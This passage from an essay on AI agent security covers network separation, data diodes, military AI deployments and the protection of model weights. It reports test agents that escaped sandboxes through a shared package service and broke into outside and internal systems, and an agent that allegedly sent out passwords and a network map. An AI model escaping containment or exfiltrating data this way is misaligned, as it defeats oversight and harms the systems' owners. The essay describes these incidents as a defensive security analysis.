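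*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that training can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks, that outside controls cost engineering effort and usefulness, and that false data can corrupt an agent's actions even if the agent never obeys an instruction in it. But it rejects any system in which the model's behaviour is the only barrier. That seems right for any rule that somebody can write down, such as "Do not show Nuclear documents to people outside the compartment", though "give Ben an accurate summary" isn't a rule of that kind.

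### A comparison with invented figures

Suppose an assistant's filter fails once in every million queries, and each failure leaks one document. Over 10 million queries a year, the loss is

10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 documents.

Suppose also that the host stores a million documents, and that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that an intruder takes it over and copies them all. The expected loss is

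0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 documents a year.

These figures are invented, but they show how large the difference can be. A perfect filter would save 10 documents a year, while halving the chance of a breach would save 10,000. The two losses would be equal only if the chance of a breach fell to one in 100,000.

An organisation's own incident record would probably suggest the opposite. The chance of ten years without a breach is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. Most organisations in this position would therefore see about 100 leaks through the filter in a decade and none through the host, and might conclude that the filter was the problem.

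The calculation treats all documents as equally valuable, although one agent's name may matter more than thousands of routine reports. It also uses an average failure rate for the filter, which would be far too low if an attacker found a wording that gets past it.

Dividing the documents among 20 hosts does less than one might expect. If every host has the same 2 per cent chance of a breach, the expected loss is still

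20 × 0.02 × 50,000 = 20,000 documents.

The chance that at least one of the 20 hosts is breached in a given year rises to about 33 per cent, but losing everything at once becomes extremely unlikely if the breaches are independent. They are not independent if one administrator's password opens every host. To reduce the expected loss, the organisation has to put its most sensitive documents on hosts that are harder to break into.

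### One copy of the model for each network

Armed forces do this by building a separate network for each level, with its own machines, documents and copy of the model. Cara's computer has no connection to the Secret network, so she cannot send it requests that a monitor would have to judge.

Because weights carry the join of their training documents' labels, a copy tuned on secrets may move up to a higher network but not down to a lower one:

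| Weights | Unclassified network | Network at (Secret, {Crypto}) | Network at (Top Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | yes | yes | yes |
| Tuned on D1 | no | yes | yes |
| Tuned on D2 | no | no | yes |

Tuned weights therefore cannot go back to the developer's ordinary offices for repair. The conversation in which the model made a mistake cannot go back either, because the prompt may contain secrets. Engineers who want to study the mistake need clearances and must work on the high network.

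Networks are usually separated by classification level rather than by compartment. The US military has three main ones: NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for classified material and JWICS for Top Secret. Ann and Ben could both have accounts on the Secret network, which contains D1 and D2, so separate wiring doesn't keep D2 from Ann. Adapters, permission filters and label checks have to do that inside the network. If those controls fail, the separate wiring still keeps Cara off the Secret network.

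### One-way links and guards

A high network needs a steady supply of software, public documents and news from lower networks. An ordinary connection is unsafe for this because the receiving machine acknowledges each batch of data, and a Trojan horse on the high side could encode a secret in the timing of the acknowledgements. A data diode avoids this problem because it is a link with no return path. A common design puts a light source at the low end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the high end.

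The sender then cannot find out whether anything arrived. Suppose a model's weights occupy one terabyte and cross as a billion packets of 1,000 bytes, and that one packet in a million goes missing. A single pass loses about 1,000 packets, and the receiver has no way to ask for them again. If the losses are independent, sending everything twice reduces the expected number of missing packets to

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001² = 0.001.

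At 10 gigabits a second, each pass takes about 13 minutes. The receiver can then hash the file and compare the result with the developer's published hash.

A matching hash confirms that the file is the one the developer released, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warns that malicious code could act normally on an unclassified system and differently on a classified one (IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*). The same could be true of weights. Hostile weights on a network with no outward path could mislead Ben, but they could not send D2 to anyone outside.

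Some information has to come down, such as a warning for troops whose radios are not cleared for its source. A cross-domain guard inspects what passes between networks of different levels. In Bell–LaPadula terms it is a trusted subject, so its task should be narrow enough to check. A guard that accepts only a form with ten fields, each with four permitted values, limits every message to

log₂ 4¹⁰ = 20 bits.

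A page of 3,000 eight-bit characters can carry up to 24,000 bits. The theorem about filters by Glukhov and colleagues also applies to guards that read free text for its meaning. An assistant normally produces free text, so its replies are among the hardest things to pass safely to a lower level. It is safest for a cleared person to write the outgoing message in the fixed form.

Searching the web from a high network is also a write-down. If Ben's assistant looks up the properties of sodium, the query reveals to the outside server's operator that someone on the Secret network is interested in sodium. The network can instead keep a copy of useful public pages for the assistant to search, though the copy will only be as recent as the last delivery through the diode.

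### The cost in machines and time

A network with few users still needs enough processors to hold the whole model. In a hypothetical example, the model needs at least 16 GPUs, and a single shared service would need 160. If the unclassified network has 90 per cent of the traffic, the Secret network 9 per cent and the Top Secret network 1 per cent, they need 144, 16 and 16 GPUs. The total is 176, only 10 per cent more than the shared service. But giving each of the 21 labels in Sandhu's military scheme its own network would take at least 21 × 16 = 336 GPUs. This is a good reason to separate ranks by network and compartments by a method that needs fewer GPUs.

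Delay may be the larger drawback. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the US military's unclassified assistant. Military staff could use it from 31 August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. That was more than six months for a network without classified information. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent that the AI industry's leader changes every month and perhaps every week.

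Slow updates also leave known flaws in place for longer. Network isolation makes these flaws harder for outside attackers to reach, but not for insiders.

### AI on the US military's networks

The Pentagon assigns an impact level to each cloud service according to the information it may hold. By December 2026 the public position was roughly this:

| Impact level | Information | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|
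| 5 | sensitive but unclassified | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok through GenAI.mil |
| 6 | up to Secret | agreements with eight companies |
| 7 | the most highly classified systems | agreements with the same eight |

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Grok and ChatGPT joined in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use it, and almost 1.7 million had done so by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

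The agreements of 1 May cover SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that level 7 is only a semi-official term, that some of the companies were still settling their contracts, and that the Pentagon gave no date for the models to arrive. It was unclear how much the agreements would change for Amazon and Microsoft, which had worked on classified systems for years (AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*).

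The announcement by the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, does not explain how an assistant on a level 6 or 7 network will keep compartments apart. On 27 October Michael ordered a review of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. It will examine the buildings they need, how suppliers get access to customers' data, and how to approve one service for several military departments and intelligence agencies at once (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*). The review had to start by 26 November and may take a year. A service shared by several agencies would have to solve the problem of Ann and Ben inside one network.

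Restricted tools give staff a reason to use other ones. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect GenAI.mil to an inbox. The official's inability to build agents is hard to reconcile with the War Department's statement in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them, unless access varies by office.

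In October, WIRED alleged that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude Code agent to a NIPRNet system used by several intelligence agencies. According to IBTimes UK, the agent worked there for about two months with the contractor's administrator rights and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found no merit in the allegations. As far as is publicly known, the system held no classified information. If the account is accurate, one administrator's login was enough to give an outside agent control of machines that belong in the trusted computing base.

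### The removal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic has said it was the first AI company to deploy leading models on classified US government networks, in June 2024 (Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). It refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

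A California court struck down one declaration in August. In late September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

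Michael had expected the last classified work to be moved off Anthropic's models by the end of September. On 20 November he said on television that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His statement suggests the move is largely complete, but it does not rule out that a copy remains. In May, Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Mythos despite the ban.

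Part of the court's reasoning concerns the trusted computing base. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's copy of Claude after deployment. The judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. An isolated network keeps a supplier away from a copy already in use, but each new version still comes from the supplier, and nobody can inspect the weights for hidden behaviour. This also applies to the companies that replaced Anthropic. Using several suppliers makes it easier for the Pentagon to drop one, but it also increases the number of outside organisations whose weights the Pentagon has to accept.

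### Tests that were not isolated

A network can also have an outward path that its designers overlooked. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Each run was supposed to be in its own sandbox with restricted internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the tests, and no outside attacker directed the agents.

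*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the escape to a shared service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. The designers had blocked direct internet connections, but the service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. It also let agents store data that other runs could read, so supposedly separate runs could communicate.

The second fault is another form of the shared memory described in the Bell–LaPadula predictions. If 100 isolated runs can all write to and read from one service, that service connects all 4,950 pairs of runs (100 × 99/2). Engineers could avoid both faults by copying approved packages into a read-only store before a test begins and giving the store no outward connection. Any package missing from the store would then be unavailable until somebody added it.

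Some critics conclude from incidents like this that no outside control will contain a sufficiently capable model, because the model will find whatever weakness the builders left. The position paper replies that these controls failed because they did not cover every route, so the principle of checking every request is still sound. This reply is reasonable but limited, because almost any escape can be described afterwards as an unchecked route. Engineers need to find all the routes beforehand, which the paper acknowledges is difficult when isolation depends on large, general-purpose services. Physical separation is easier to verify, since a person can look for a cable more reliably than for a flaw in a package server, but the inspection still has to include every service that a supposedly isolated machine can reach.

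### What a thief gets with the weights

The developer's servers check the account, apply the tier, run the classifiers, keep the logs and revoke access. A thief who copies the weights can run them on other machines without these controls. Only behaviour trained into the weights, such as refusals, remains, and the thief can weaken it with further training.

Stealing weights has the greatest effect where tiers share a model. Anthropic's public Fable 5.1 and restricted Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so anyone who steals the public model's weights also has the restricted model. If a company has tuned its model on D1 and D2, the thief also gets whatever the model learned from them, regardless of which users the company allowed to use the model. If an organisation keeps its documents in a retrieval store instead, stealing the weights does not expose them, although an intruder who can reach the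 weights may also be able to reach the store.

Model weights are large, which helps the defender. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, but more than nine days if the machines that hold the weights can send out no more than 10 megabits per second in total. Replies are mostly short text, so a fairly low limit may not inconvenience users. The limit gives the organisation time to notice a theft over the network, but it does not prevent somebody from carrying out a disk.

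### RAND's security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is defined by the attackers it should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | leading state agencies in their routine operations |
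| 5 | the most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations |

The RAND study "Securing AI Model Weights" identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimated which attackers could manage each one. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, says it recommends the top two security levels for models with dangerous capabilities whose theft would pose a serious risk. The study also strongly recommends confidential computing at those levels.

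The leading companies appear to be well short of that. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify this and that neither company had immediately commented. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both companies below level 3. Level 3 is not designed to stop a foreign intelligence service, so the difference between these accounts hardly matters for that threat. Both companies sell models that they consider too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and a state that stole the weights could avoid those safeguards.

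Level 3 looks achievable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns it into 262 controls, adapted from a US government catalogue, against the 31 attacks that are easiest for such attackers to carry out. RAND estimates that a company could introduce the controls in six to 12 months. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US standards agency, offers basic recommendations for data centres.

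Level 5 is much further away. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the best current practice at leading AI developers does not reach it. Some of Level 5's requirements, such as new buildings and special hardware, take years to plan.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a level 5 facility for running finished models, built from strictly separated parts, data diodes and communication rules mathematically proved correct. RAND says that proven technology is enough to build one today, but it recommends beginning detailed design and prototypes. The centre would have few outside connections, fixed software and tight limits on who may enter. RAND suggests it for national security and emergency response, and accepts that these restrictions make it unsuitable for most other work.
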